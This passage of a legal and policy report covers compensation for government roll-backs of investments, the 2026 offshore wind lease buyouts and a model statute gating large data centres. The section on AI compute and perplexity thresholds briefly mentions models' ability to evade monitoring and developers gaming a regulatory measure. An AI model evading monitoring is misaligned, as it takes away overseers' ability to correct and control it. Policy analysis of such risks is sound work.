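Suppliers have a weaker claim than the owner. In *Omnia Commercial v. United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output, so a customer lost its contract to buy steel cheaply. The Court held that the government had frustrated the contract but had not taken it. A chip manufacturer that loses a large order because of a roll-back would probably have to recover what it could from the buyer.

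### When the government breaks a promise

An owner with a government contract may not need to prove a taking. During the savings bank crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy banks to take over failing ones by promising favourable accounting treatment. Congress restricted that treatment in 1989, which left some of the banks with too little capital to stay open. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government owed damages.

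Congress was free to change the law, but the main opinion in *Winstar* read the contracts as promises that the government would bear the cost of a change. Courts assume that a government has kept its power to legislate unless it has unmistakably said otherwise, and a law of general application can sometimes excuse the government from its contracts. An ordinary building permit is not a contract, so a developer that wants *Winstar* protection needs a signed agreement that puts the risk of new rules on the government.

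The amount of damages depends heavily on what the court tries to restore. Damages can cover the profit the company expected, the money it spent in reliance on the promise, or only what it gave the government. Glendale Federal Bank, one of the *Winstar* plaintiffs, first won about $909 million. After an appeals court rejected the trial judge's method, the bank received about $381 million for the costs of relying on the promise.

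Oil companies have won refunds for offshore leases they could not use. Two companies paid $156 million in 1981 for the right to explore off North Carolina. In 1990, Congress passed a law that delayed their plans. In *Mobil Oil Exploration v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court ordered a full refund, and the companies did not have to show that they would have received permission to drill.

A court can also order a refund when the government should not have sold the rights. Thuermer (2026), in *Feds, Wyoming must refund $109M for illegal oil, gas leases*, reports on such a judgment involving land in grouse habitat. The judge still let companies keep operating wells that were already producing.

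### How Germany paid for its nuclear phase-out

In 2002 Germany gave each of its nuclear power stations a fixed amount of electricity it could still produce before closing. In late 2010 a new government extended the stations' lives by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, parliament cancelled the extension and set closing dates for every reactor, the last in 2022.

The Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of this law in December 2016. It held that the state had not expropriated the utilities, because it had not acquired their property. But it found that the law restricted their property unfairly in two respects. Some companies could not use all the electricity allowances they had received in 2002, and some had invested in their reactors during the few months when the extension was in force. The court did not require payment for the extra years, because the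 utilities had gained them through a political decision and not through their own investment.

In 2020 the court held that Parliament's first compensation law had never taken effect and that its terms were inadequate. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion, including €1.4 billion to the Swedish company Vattenfall and €880 million to RWE. In return, the companies ended their lawsuits, including Vattenfall's investment treaty claim for €4.7 billion plus interest.

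An American court applying *Penn Central* might separate the claims in a similar way, since money spent in reliance on an official decision counts for more than a hope of future profit. The German result also shows that changing policy quickly can be expensive. If the government had not granted the extension in 2010, nobody could have claimed for money spent in reliance on it.

Before parliament acted in 2011, German officials had shut the country's oldest reactors for three months. E.ON sued for about €380 million but lost in a regional court in 2016, partly because it had not challenged the shutdown when it happened. An owner that complies with a pause without challenging it may therefore lose its claim to compensation.

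### The forced sale of Upp

British courts apply the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects possessions but lets states restrict them in the public interest. A state that takes property outright must normally pay a sum reasonably related to the property's value. The sum can be less than full market price, as the European Court of Human Rights accepted in *Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986), a case about nationalised shipbuilders and aircraft makers.

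When British ministers made LetterOne sell the broadband company Upp, LetterOne had to find a private buyer and kept the proceeds. Virgin Media O2 took over the business in 2023. LetterOne argued that the order breached its property rights, but the High Court upheld the order in 2024 even though the government had paid no compensation.

LetterOne had bought Upp in January 2021, two months after the government published the bill that became the National Security and Investment Act. The bill proposed letting ministers review deals made before it became law. The owner of a half-built data centre would have a better argument if the power to stop the project did not exist when the owner invested.

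A forced sale costs the government little only if someone can lawfully buy and run the business. Upp's network, for example, was just as useful to Virgin Media O2 as to its previous owner. If an authority objects to a data centre itself rather than its owner, no buyer will pay for a working data centre, and the owner can sell only the land, buildings and machines.

### Claims under investment treaties

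Most investment treaties forbid a state from expropriating a foreign investment without promptly paying its market value. The ban usually also covers indirect expropriation, meaning measures that leave the investor with title to the investment but destroy most of its value. An investor can also claim that the state denied it "fair and equitable treatment", for example by acting arbitrarily or by breaking a specific assurance it had relied on. This claim is often easier to prove because it does not require a near-total loss of value.

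Many treaties contain an exception for essential security interests. Under some, the state decides for itself what its security requires, subject at most to a test of good faith, while under others, arbitrators examine whether the state's measure was necessary.

In 2011 India cancelled a contract that gave the company Devas the use of satellite spectrum, saying that it needed the spectrum for defence and other public purposes. Investors from Mauritius and Germany brought separate claims, and the two tribunals reached different results. In the Mauritian case, the tribunal decided in 2016 that security justified taking back 60% of the spectrum but that India had to pay for the other 40%. In the German case, the tribunal held that the security exception did not protect India at all. An authority that has both security and commercial reasons for a roll-back may therefore have to pay for the part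 that security does not justify.

Investors can use these rules only if their home country has a suitable treaty with the host state. American owners cannot bring a treaty claim against the United States. Neither can most western European investors, because the United States has no treaty with Denmark, France, Germany or the UK that allows investors to start arbitration. Ørsted, TotalEnergies and RWE therefore had to rely on American law.

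Vattenfall brought its claim against Germany under the Energy Charter Treaty, but a Swedish company would now find this much harder. The EU's highest court has since ruled that EU law does not allow investors from one member state to take another member state to arbitration under the treaty, and both Germany and the EU have left it. Other investors can still rely on a clause that protects existing investments for 20 years after a state leaves.

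A shareholder can usually claim for the fall in value of its own stake, even if it owns only a minority of the company. But it cannot gain the right to claim by moving its stake to a company in another country once a dispute is foreseeable. Philip Morris transferred its Australian business to a Hong Kong company before challenging Australia's plain packaging law for cigarettes, and in 2015 arbitrators dismissed the claim as an abuse of process.

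### Buying out the wind developers

A government can avoid all these disputes by agreeing on a price with the owner. The Trump administration began doing this with offshore wind in March 2026, after courts blocked its stop-work orders.

The Department of the Interior's *Interior and TotalEnergies Agree to End Offshore Wind Projects* (2026) describes the first deal. TotalEnergies had paid $795 million for the Attentive Energy lease off New York and about $133 million for a lease off North Carolina. The company agreed to invest the same total, about $928 million, in American oil and gas. The government would then cancel the leases and refund the payments in full. TotalEnergies also promised not to develop new offshore wind projects in the United States.

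The company had built nothing on either site. BOEM records that in September 2024 Attentive submitted a construction plan for one 1,545-megawatt project. The government was therefore buying out an early-stage investment, in which the lease was probably the largest cost.

Other developers soon made similar agreements. Interior announced deals with Bluepoint Wind and Golden State Wind in *Interior Announces Two Historic Agreements to Promote Affordable, Reliable Energy Production* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Trump Erases Another $765 Million in Offshore Wind Leases* (2026) reports the deal with Invenergy, which allows some of the money to go to geothermal projects. In *Trump administration's latest buyback of offshore wind leases*, McDermott (2026) reports the payments to RWE and the other later sellers.

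| Company | Announced in 2026 | Payment | Leases given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| TotalEnergies | 23 March | $928 million | Two, off New York and North Carolina |
| Bluepoint Wind and Golden State Wind | 27 April | Nearly $900 million together | One each, off New York and California |
| Invenergy | 17 June | $765 million | Four, including sites off New Jersey and in the Gulf of Maine |
| RWE | 6 August | $1.22 billion | Three, off New York, California and Louisiana |

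With a further deal with Duke Energy, the total had reached roughly $3.9 billion by August.

The payment to RWE was slightly below the $1.26 billion its leases had cost at auction, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration to Pay RWE $1.22B in Fifth Deal*. RWE said it saw "no path forward" to permits for the foreseeable future. This explains why a developer might accept its money back without interest or profit. It also shows how much the government's own conduct affected the price, since a lease is worth little to a company that cannot get permits.

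### The states' case against the buyouts

New York and six other states sued on 2 June over the Attentive lease. They object to both the source of the money and the way Interior cancelled the lease.

The money came from the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation that pays court judgments and legal settlements against the United States. In *Written Testimony of Edward Ahn*, Ahn (2026) told a House committee that Congress created the fund in 1956 to avoid voting on each payment. Ahn, who runs an environmental group, argued that the administration was using the fund to carry out an energy policy that Congress had never funded.

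By law, the fund covers only payments "not otherwise provided for". It can pay to settle a lawsuit that is pending or imminent, but TotalEnergies had not sued. In their complaint, the states describe the deal as a "sham settlement" between parties who were not really opponents. According to Utility Dive, the states cite a remark by TotalEnergies' chief executive that the agreement "came from us".

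The states also say that the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act already provides for this kind of payment. When Interior cancels a lease under the provision they cite, the Act generally entitles the holder to either the lease's fair value or what the holder has spent on it plus interest, whichever is lower. If years of federal opposition had pushed the Attentive lease's value below $795 million, that formula could have produced a smaller payment than the full refund.

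The Act also sets a procedure for cancelling a lease. *AG Campbell Sues U.S. Department Of The Interior* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026) explains that Interior must hold a hearing, find that continuing the lease would probably cause serious harm, and decide that cancelling it would do more good than keeping it. The states say that Interior did none of this, and that it also did not coordinate with their governors, study the environmental effects or explain why it had changed its position on security.

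Tony Irish, a former Interior lawyer, raised two further problems in *Trump's $1B deal sinking offshore wind draws legal scrutiny* (2026), an E&E News article reprinted by Rep. Huffman's office. The leases allowed cancellation only after a five-year suspension, or a shorter one at the company's request, and Interior had not suspended them. The agreement also counted investments that TotalEnergies had made since 18 November 2025, but the government had said in other litigation that Interior first had access to the classified wind report on 26 November. If the parties were already negotiating before then, the report cannot have been the original reason for the deal. However, the 18 November date may only mean that they later agreed to count earlier spending.

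The date also suggests that the investment condition cost TotalEnergies little. On 17 April, less than four weeks after the agreement, Interior certified that the company had invested the full $795 million tied to the New York lease. The company had put money into the same Texas gas project the year before.

### The government's reply

The government says in the settlement agreements that a lawsuit was imminent. It says Interior would have suspended work on the leases because of the classified security concerns, and TotalEnergies would then have sued for breach of contract. A spokesperson told ABC News that the Justice Department had reviewed and approved the settlements. TotalEnergies says the government only returned the company's own money, and its chief executive called the loss of nearly $1 billion unacceptable, The Maritime Executive reports.

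*Mobil Oil* gives this argument some support. If the government sells an offshore lease and then wrongly prevents the buyer from using it, a court may order a full refund. By settling, the government avoided legal costs and the risk of a larger award.

The argument has two weaknesses. In *Mobil Oil* the government had already blocked the companies' plans, while Interior relied on an order it had not yet issued. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse pointed to guidance from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, that a lawsuit is not imminent merely because someone will sue if the agency does not pay. There must be a genuine dispute about whether the government owes money, or how much. If an agency could create that dispute by threatening its own contractor, it could use the fund to cancel almost any federal contract without asking Congress for money.

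The settlement's other weakness is its price. A settlement normally pays less than the full claim because the claimant might have lost. Courts had blocked all five of BOEM's earlier suspensions, so TotalEnergies might have recovered its project after only a short delay. The government nevertheless refunded the whole price of both leases. It could answer that TotalEnergies gave up interest and its other development costs.

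Elizabeth Klein, who became BOEM's director after it had sold the leases, warns that a company in a future auction could buy a lease, keep competitors off the site for years and then get its money back. With such refunds, a company would risk little money by buying a lease whose value depends on the next election.

### Where the buyout cases stand

On 22 September eight states filed two more lawsuits, challenging the $765 million Bluepoint deal in a federal court in New York and $653 million of the Invenergy payments in Maine (Warren, 2026, *NY, NJ sue Trump admin over deals to scrap offshore wind projects*). According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026, *AG Campbell Files Lawsuits Challenging Illegal Offshore Wind Buyouts*), the four cancelled projects could have powered more than four million homes. California has also sued (DiGangi and Lutz, 2026, *States sue Trump administration,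 developers over offshore wind lease buyouts*). The attorneys general accuse the developers of colluding with the administration.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether any of the buyouts was lawful. The closest ruling concerns the Justice Department's plan to use $1.8 billion from the same fund to compensate people whom the administration considers victims of political persecution. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in late May a federal judge temporarily barred the department from setting up that scheme. Because the order is temporary and concerns a different scheme, it is weak evidence of how the wind cases will end.

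The states must first show that the cancellations harm them enough to let them sue. They had planned their electricity supply around the projects, but a judge could decide that the benefit of unbuilt wind farms is too uncertain. Even if the states win, ENR notes that it is unclear whether a ruling against the deal would make TotalEnergies build. The company could get its lease back, owe the government $795 million and still have no permit.

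### The bill for the invented data centre

Suppose the federal government permanently stops the hypothetical data centre. The company has spent $6 billion and can sell the land, buildings and machines for $2 billion, so it loses $4 billion. It also has to pay its suppliers a 30% fee, or $2.7 billion, to cancel the $9 billion of equipment orders. Its total loss, excluding any lost profit, is $6.7 billion, less than half of the $15 billion at risk.

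The company's takings claim is uncertain. It keeps $2 billion of property, so it has not suffered the total loss that *Lucas* requires. Under *Penn Central*, its vested right and its spending count in its favour. If a buyer would have paid $8 billion for the unfinished project and taken over its contracts, the order has destroyed at least 75% of the project's value. The government would reply that it acted to prevent serious harm and never used the property. The government would have a better chance if the order applied to every large data centre than if it named one company.

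If the company wins, the award depends on what the law requires the government to compensate. The table compares a project worth $8 billion just before the order with one worth only $3 billion because demand for computing has fallen. It assumes that the company's spending included $200 million paid to the government for the right to use the site.

| What the law pays | Project worth $8 billion | Project worth $3 billion |
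|---|---|---|
| Lost market value plus cancellation fees | $8.7 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Lost market value only | $6.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Costs incurred, after resale | $6.7 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Refund of payments to the government | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion |

A claim under American takings law might produce the result in the second row, because the government generally has to pay for the property but not for the owner's other losses. A breach-of-contract claim could produce the result in any of the other rows, depending on what the government promised and what the company can prove.

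Reimbursing a company's costs protects it from its own bad investment. If the project is worth only $3 billion, the company would receive $3 billion more than it lost through the order, and might welcome a roll-back. The offshore leasing statute avoids this by setting compensation at the lower of value and cost. A refund is the cheapest rule for the government, but it suits a wind lease much better than a data centre. TotalEnergies' main cost was probably the lease, while the data centre's owner has paid almost all its money to builders and suppliers rather than to the government.

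The foreign investor's 20% share of an $8.7 billion loss would be $1.74 billion if the company has no debt. The investor could claim that sum only if its home country has a suitable treaty with the United States, and arbitrators would deduct anything it had already received through the company.

The government can also use these figures to price a buyout. If its lawyers think the company has a 40% chance of winning a $6 billion takings award, the claim is worth about $2.4 billion, and an offer near that sum would be a recognisable compromise. The company might hold out for more, since it stands to lose $8.7 billion, but the government would need a reason other than the lawsuit to pay the full amount.

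## Writing a gating rule that can survive challenge

Most of the cost of a late roll-back comes from money the owner spent after the government could have objected. A statute can make the government decide earlier by requiring every project of a certain kind to pass a gate. The United States already has several such gates, which courts have tested over decades, so the drafter of a new one can copy the parts that worked.

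### How existing gates work

Under title 15 of the U.S. Code, companies cannot complete a large merger until they have notified the Justice Department and the FTC and waited 30 days. The wait starts automatically, and before it ends, either agency can demand more documents, which extends it until 30 days after the companies have supplied them. Only a court can extend it further. If the agencies do nothing, the companies can complete the deal, but the agencies may still sue later to undo it. This rule would not cover the hypothetical data centre, because the statute exempts goods and land bought in the ordinary course of business.

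Foreign investment review relies more on incentives. Companies need not notify CFIUS of most deals, but any deal they do not notify stays open to review indefinitely. Under title 50 of the U.S. Code, CFIUS has 45 days for a review, 45 for an investigation and 15 more in extraordinary circumstances. The president then has 15 days to decide, for a maximum of 120. The statute does not treat a missed deadline as approval.

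CFIUS often negotiates conditions instead of recommending a ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) counts 207 full notices in 2025. CFIUS adopted conditions for 25 of them, and companies abandoned 7 deals because they could not resolve CFIUS's concerns.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) originally required one licence to build a reactor and another to run it. By the second decision, the owner had already paid for nearly all of the construction. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion, but state and county officials refused to take part in evacuation planning, and the plant closed without selling power commercially. Since 1989 a developer has been able to apply for a combined licence, which approves construction and operation together and lists the tests that the finished plant must pass. An opponent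 who wants a hearing just before the plant starts generally has to show that it fails one of those tests.

If the NRC is late with a licensing decision, the developer has to keep waiting. In May 2025 President Trump told the agency to adopt an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors, enforced by capping the fees it can charge. The NRC's rules do not stop a developer from ordering components before it has a licence, so the developer can commit a lot of money before the NRC decides.

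A company that wants to build an interstate gas pipeline needs a certificate from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The certificate usually comes with conditions, and the company may not start construction until FERC's staff confirm that it has met those that apply. FERC has no fixed deadline for deciding on the certificate. Objectors must ask FERC to reconsider before they can sue. If FERC does not act within 30 days, the law treats the request as denied and they can go to court. FERC used to avoid this by issuing orders that gave it more time, while construction went ahead. A federal appeals court ended that practice in *Allegheny Defense Project v. FERC* (2020).

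Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. The Commission can also order the provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, and it can make the provider's own commitments binding. The Act sets no waiting period before release, so the Commission normally acts once a model is on the market. Because these powers apply only to models, the Commission could not use them to stop a data centre.

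| Regime | What has to wait | Time limit | If the authority is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| US merger review | Completing the deal | 30 days, plus 30 after the companies answer a request for documents | The deal can go ahead, but the agencies can still sue |
| CFIUS | In most deals, nothing unless CFIUS orders it | Up to 120 days | No automatic approval |
| Nuclear licence | Construction, then loading fuel | 18 months, under the 2025 presidential order | The developer keeps waiting |
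| Gas pipeline certificate | Construction | None for the certificate; 30 days for a request to reconsider | The developer keeps waiting; objectors can go to court |
| EU AI Act | Nothing | None | The model stays on the market |

In all the American regimes, the company can usually tell in advance whether it should file, and it supplies most of the evidence. Where the wait is automatic, the authority does not have to prove harm to start it. By the time BOEM stopped the wind farms, it had no such gate left, so it had to justify each stop from the first day.

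### How agencies get around their own deadlines

Short deadlines often shift delay to periods that don't count toward them. In the EU, Better Regulation's *Article 10 Time limits for initiating proceedings and for decisions* gives the Commission 25 working days for its first decision on a merger, or 35 in some cases. If the Commission misses the deadline, the law treats the merger as approved. But Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* notes that talks before a complex filing can last many months, and that the Commission can stop the clock if a company does not answer a formal request in time.

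In the United States, companies withdrew 58 CFIUS notices during investigations in 2025 and refiled most of them, which restarts the review period. Merging companies can take months to answer a request for documents. The Justice Department has tried to shorten that time with a more targeted request and a new model timetable, according to Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option*.

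Courts do not always accept these workarounds. Under the Clean Water Act, a state has at most a year to object to a federally licensed project that affects its water. California and Oregon let the owner of several dams withdraw and resubmit the same request every year for more than a decade. In *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. FERC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit held that the states had lost their right to object.

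### Choosing the trigger

A trigger should be a number that the owner can calculate before it acts and an outsider can check. The restraint regime Barnett describes uses training compute, the number of calculations a developer performs to train a model. A developer can estimate this in advance from its chips and training schedule.

A compute threshold goes out of date. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years at the slower rate, and less than 10²³ at the faster one. Barnett would therefore restrict some research as well as training, and lower the threshold when necessary.

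Some compute thresholds may already be too high. California's 2025 law on advanced AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language report, quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than that in a single training run. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk, and lets the Commission change the figure without new legislation.

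OpenAI prefers to measure the model itself. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki suggested basing these limits on perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, so a lower score is better. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea, proposing that a laboratory should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

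Perplexity captures efficiency improvements that a compute threshold misses. For this reason, a researcher at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, called it a much better measure than compute alone (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomes shared measures but objects to relying on perplexity because it ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to his figures, reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining score than its o3 model but scored lower on Anthropic's index of overall ability, 137 to o3's 149, so a limit based on pretraining would have stopped the weaker model first.

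Kaplan also argues that a developer could easily game the measure by changing its training so that the pretraining score looks worse while the finished model is just as capable. A company could then lawfully avoid a legal trigger based on the measure, and an agency that kept using it after learning this would struggle to defend it as rational. Third, he argues that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in which measure prevails, but the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 supports his first point.

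He would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. A developer would find this combination harder to game. But the developer could not be sure of the results before training, so it might learn only after building the model that it had needed permission.

None of these measures can trigger a gate for a data centre, because the model does not exist when the developer orders the chips. The site's maximum power demand is a more practical trigger. The utility has to know it, and a developer that understates it may not get enough electricity. Power demand is a poor measure of danger, since a harmless data centre can use as much as a dangerous one. The trigger should therefore determine only who has to file, and the agency should consider danger when it decides whether to hold the project.

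### A model rule: who files, and when

The model rule below is a federal statute for data centres, and "the Agency" is whichever body Congress chooses to run it.

> 1. This Act covers anyone who builds or enlarges a data centre in the United States. The Agency may approve a project, approve it with conditions, hold it or refuse it.

Congress could instead name one company, as it did in the TikTok law, which the Supreme Court upheld. But a named company can claim that Congress is punishing it without a trial. Listing each power separately avoids disputes like the one over whether BOEM had the power to stop Revolution Wind.

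> 2. The owner must file if the site's maximum power demand, counting every phase and any linked site, will be 100 megawatts or more, or if an expansion will add 100 megawatts.

British ministers can call in acquisitions for review case by case, which is more flexible than a fixed threshold. But a fixed threshold gives owners clearer notice and makes it harder for them to claim that officials singled them out, as DC BLOX claimed in Nashville. The level is a policy choice. New York's moratorium starts at 50 megawatts and the national bill at 20. Counting linked sites together stops a developer from splitting one project into several of 99 megawatts.

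> 3. The owner must file before it starts construction or commits more than 10% of the project's budget to equipment, whichever comes first. It must supply its plans, main contracts and lenders' deadlines. The filing is treated as complete unless the Agency, within ten working days, lists what is missing.

A gate that covered only construction, like the one for reactors, would let the hypothetical company sign its $9 billion of equipment orders first. The documents give the Agency the evidence it needs to decide. The ten-day limit prevents the Agency from delaying the start of the clock indefinitely.

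> 4. The owner may not pass that point until 60 days after the filing is complete. If the Agency has not acted by then, the owner may go ahead.

The drafter could make the owner wait for express approval, as the NRC does. That protects the public if the Agency is short of staff, but it lets officials block a project by ignoring it. A court struck down the halt on wind approvals partly because it was indefinite. Under the model rule, projects pass by default, so dangerous ones will go ahead unless Congress funds enough staff to read the filings.

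### Holding a project for longer

> 5. A named official may hold the project for up to 90 more days. The official must first find, on evidence about this project, that going ahead creates a substantial risk to national security or public safety that the Agency could not prevent by acting later.

A broad phrase such as "the public interest", which legislators often prefer, makes the Agency's power hard to dispute but does not supply reasons for a particular decision. BOEM lost all five injunction rulings largely because it had not explained its orders. The final condition requires the official to consider timing, including whether an order not to switch the machines on would be enough.

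The official should be named, because responsibility is otherwise easy to spread across a committee. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for an identifiable person behind each decision, and for a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. The Agency could meet the second demand by practising each year how to issue and lift a hold.

> 6. By day 30 the Agency must give the owner its unclassified evidence and a summary of anything secret. The owner has 15 days to reply, and the official must answer the reply in the decision. If the owner sues, the judge may read the secret evidence in private.

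Many agencies would rather act before hearing from the owner, so that the owner cannot rush to finish. Here the owner cannot commit the money in the meantime, so the Agency loses little by giving notice. The clause prevents the government's error in *Ralls*, where a court held that the government should have shown the company the unclassified evidence.

> 7. Before the Agency holds or refuses a project, it must explain why imposing conditions or stopping part of the work would not be enough. When it approves a project, it must list any tests the site must pass before operating.

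The first sentence requires the explanation that Judge Lamberth found missing in the Revolution Wind case. If an agency waits to set operating tests until it knows more, the owner could finish a site that never enters commercial operation, as happened at Shoreham. Under a combined nuclear licence, the regulator checks the finished site against criteria set before construction, without reopening the whole decision.

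> 8. The hold ends after 90 days. The Agency may renew it once, for up to 90 days, on new written findings. It must then approve or refuse the project.

Under the model rule, the longest possible wait is 240 days from a complete filing, well below the one year that the Supreme Court treated as a warning sign of a taking in *Tahoe-Sierra*. Officials must make new findings to renew a hold, so they cannot renew it merely because they have not finished. The national moratorium bill, by contrast, would keep the ban in place until Congress had enacted safeguards.

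### Investors, rivals and compensation

> 9. The owner may disclose that an order exists, how long it lasts and what it will cost. The Attorney General may delay disclosure for up to 30 days, and once more for another 30, by finding in writing that it would endanger national security. If the owner objects, the government must justify the delay in court. A delay excuses silence, but it does not excuse false statements or sales of shares to investors who don't know about the order.

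Officials could instead ask the company to keep quiet, but a request would not excuse the company from securities law. The right to a court hearing follows *Doe v. Mukasey*, which required one for a similar secrecy order. Congress cannot waive the EU's disclosure rules, so an owner with shares listed there may still have to publish.

> 10. A company does not break the antitrust laws by doing what an order under this Act requires. This does not protect agreements between rivals that go beyond what the order requires.

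Felstead's proposed wider safe harbours would help with joint testing, but a narrow clause is safer for a pause because the Agency can order each company separately and the companies do not need to negotiate with one another. The clause also resolves the problem in *Socony-Vacuum*, where encouragement from officials gave oil companies no immunity. OpenAI's proposed limits would carry much less antitrust risk if a regulator imposed them than if the laboratories agreed on them.

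> 11. The Agency pays nothing for a wait or refusal at the gate unless the Constitution requires payment. If the government later stops an approved project that has met its conditions, it pays reasonable cancellation fees plus the lower of the owner's unrecovered spending and the project's lost market value. These payments come from money that Congress has set aside.

For the invented data centre, this formula gives $6.7 billion if the project was worth $8 billion just before the order, and $3.7 billion if it was worth $3 billion. A successful takings claim might bring $6 billion in the first case and $1 billion in the second, so the formula probably pays at least what the Constitution requires in both. The government could save money by offering nothing and waiting for owners to sue, since many would lose. But lenders would charge more for the uncertainty, and officials might again improvise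 payments like the wind buyouts, which several states are challenging.

### Courts, and projects already under way

> 12. The owner may challenge a hold or refusal in the D.C. Circuit within ten days. The court must rule within 30 days and may suspend the order in the meantime.

Congress could try to bar court review, as it did for the president's decisions on foreign investment, but the court in *Ralls* still reviewed the procedure behind one of those decisions. Fast review also helps the government, because a judge who can decide the whole case within a month has less reason to issue an injunction first. The Act should also state whether a court that finds one of the Agency's regulations unlawful can strike it down for everyone or only for the company that sued. The Trump administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide that question under the APA, according to Law360's *Trump Admin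 Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*.

> 13. The Act does not stop any phase for which the owner already had every permit when the bill was introduced. The owner must still file information about that phase, and later phases must pass the gate.

Without an exemption for vested rights, owners would have strong takings claims. The exemption may also decide whether a bill becomes law. According to The Regulatory Review, Maine's governor vetoed a moratorium only because it did not exempt one data centre that already had approval. Exempting every pending application as well would reward a rush to file, though using the date of the bill's introduction as the cutoff mostly prevents this.

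### The invented data centre at the gate

Suppose the Act had already been in force when the hypothetical company was about to sign its equipment orders. The company had spent $1 billion, and it could not sign $9 billion of orders without filing because its limit was $2 billion (10% of $20 billion). At $3 million a day, the possible outcomes would cost the following amounts.

| Outcome | Delay | Cost to the owner, before any compensation |
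|---|---|---|
| The Agency takes no action | 60 days | $180 million |
| One hold, then approval | 150 days | $450 million |
| Two holds, then refusal | 240 days | Up to $1.72 billion, including the $1 billion already spent |
| No gate; the government stops the project late | None before the order | $6.7 billion (from the section on paying for a roll-back) |

The delay would probably cost less than this, because the company has borrowed less money at this stage and can finish its designs or wait for its power connection during the 60 days.

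Stopping a project at the gate puts $1 billion at stake instead of $6.7 billion, a saving of $5.7 billion. But every project has to wait, including the harmless ones. If each wait costs $180 million, the gate pays for itself when it prevents a late roll-back in at least 3.2% of projects. If every project waited the full 240 days, the break-even rate would be 12.6%. These calculations leave out any harm that a dangerous project might do to the public, which could be a much larger reason for having a gate.

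The Agency will also make mistakes, because it knows less at this stage. If it recognises only half of the projects that the government would later want to stop, the roll-back rate must reach 6.3% for the gate to break even with a 60-day wait. It may also refuse harmless projects. Suppose the finished data centre would have been worth $22 billion, $2 billion more than it cost to build. Refusing it by mistake would then lose $3 billion, including the money already spent, so two such refusals would outweigh the savings from avoiding one roll-back.

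Some of the lost investment would never appear in the Agency's records. A developer may build in another country, or choose a 99-megawatt site where a larger one would have been more efficient. The filing and the delay will burden small companies more than Amazon or Google.

Barnett argues for acting early anyway because nobody can see the point of no return in advance. That uncertainty supports requiring companies to file early and wait briefly. It is a weaker argument for refusing many projects, because it also makes mistaken refusals more likely.

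The government could not use the model rule to stop the invented project as it stands today. Clause 13 would exempt the project because the company already has its permits and has spent $6 billion. To stop it, the government would have to find another power or pay the company.

### Warning signs in a stop order

Any of these signs suggests that an order, or the rule behind it, is open to challenge.

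- The order cites a list of factors that the authority must consider, but no power to stop work.
- It has no end date, or officials can renew it without new findings.
- Officials sent the same letter to projects at very different stages.
- The authority calls the danger urgent but waited weeks to act on the evidence.
- A minister has given the public reasons that do not appear in the order.
- The danger arises only in operation, but the order stops construction.
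- The owner cannot see any of the evidence, even the unclassified part.
- The authority keeps refusing applications on the same ground without having adopted a rule. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that the Food and Drug Administration had in effect made a rule without public consultation by repeatedly rejecting flavoured e-cigarettes, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection*.
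- Only the company can measure the trigger, or it can change the number without changing the danger.
- Officials have asked the company to keep the order secret but cannot name a law that allows this.
- Officials have encouraged rivals to agree on a pause among themselves.
- The authority plans to pay the owner from a fund that Congress created for something else.
- Nobody can say who made the decision, or what the owner would have to do to get the order lifted.
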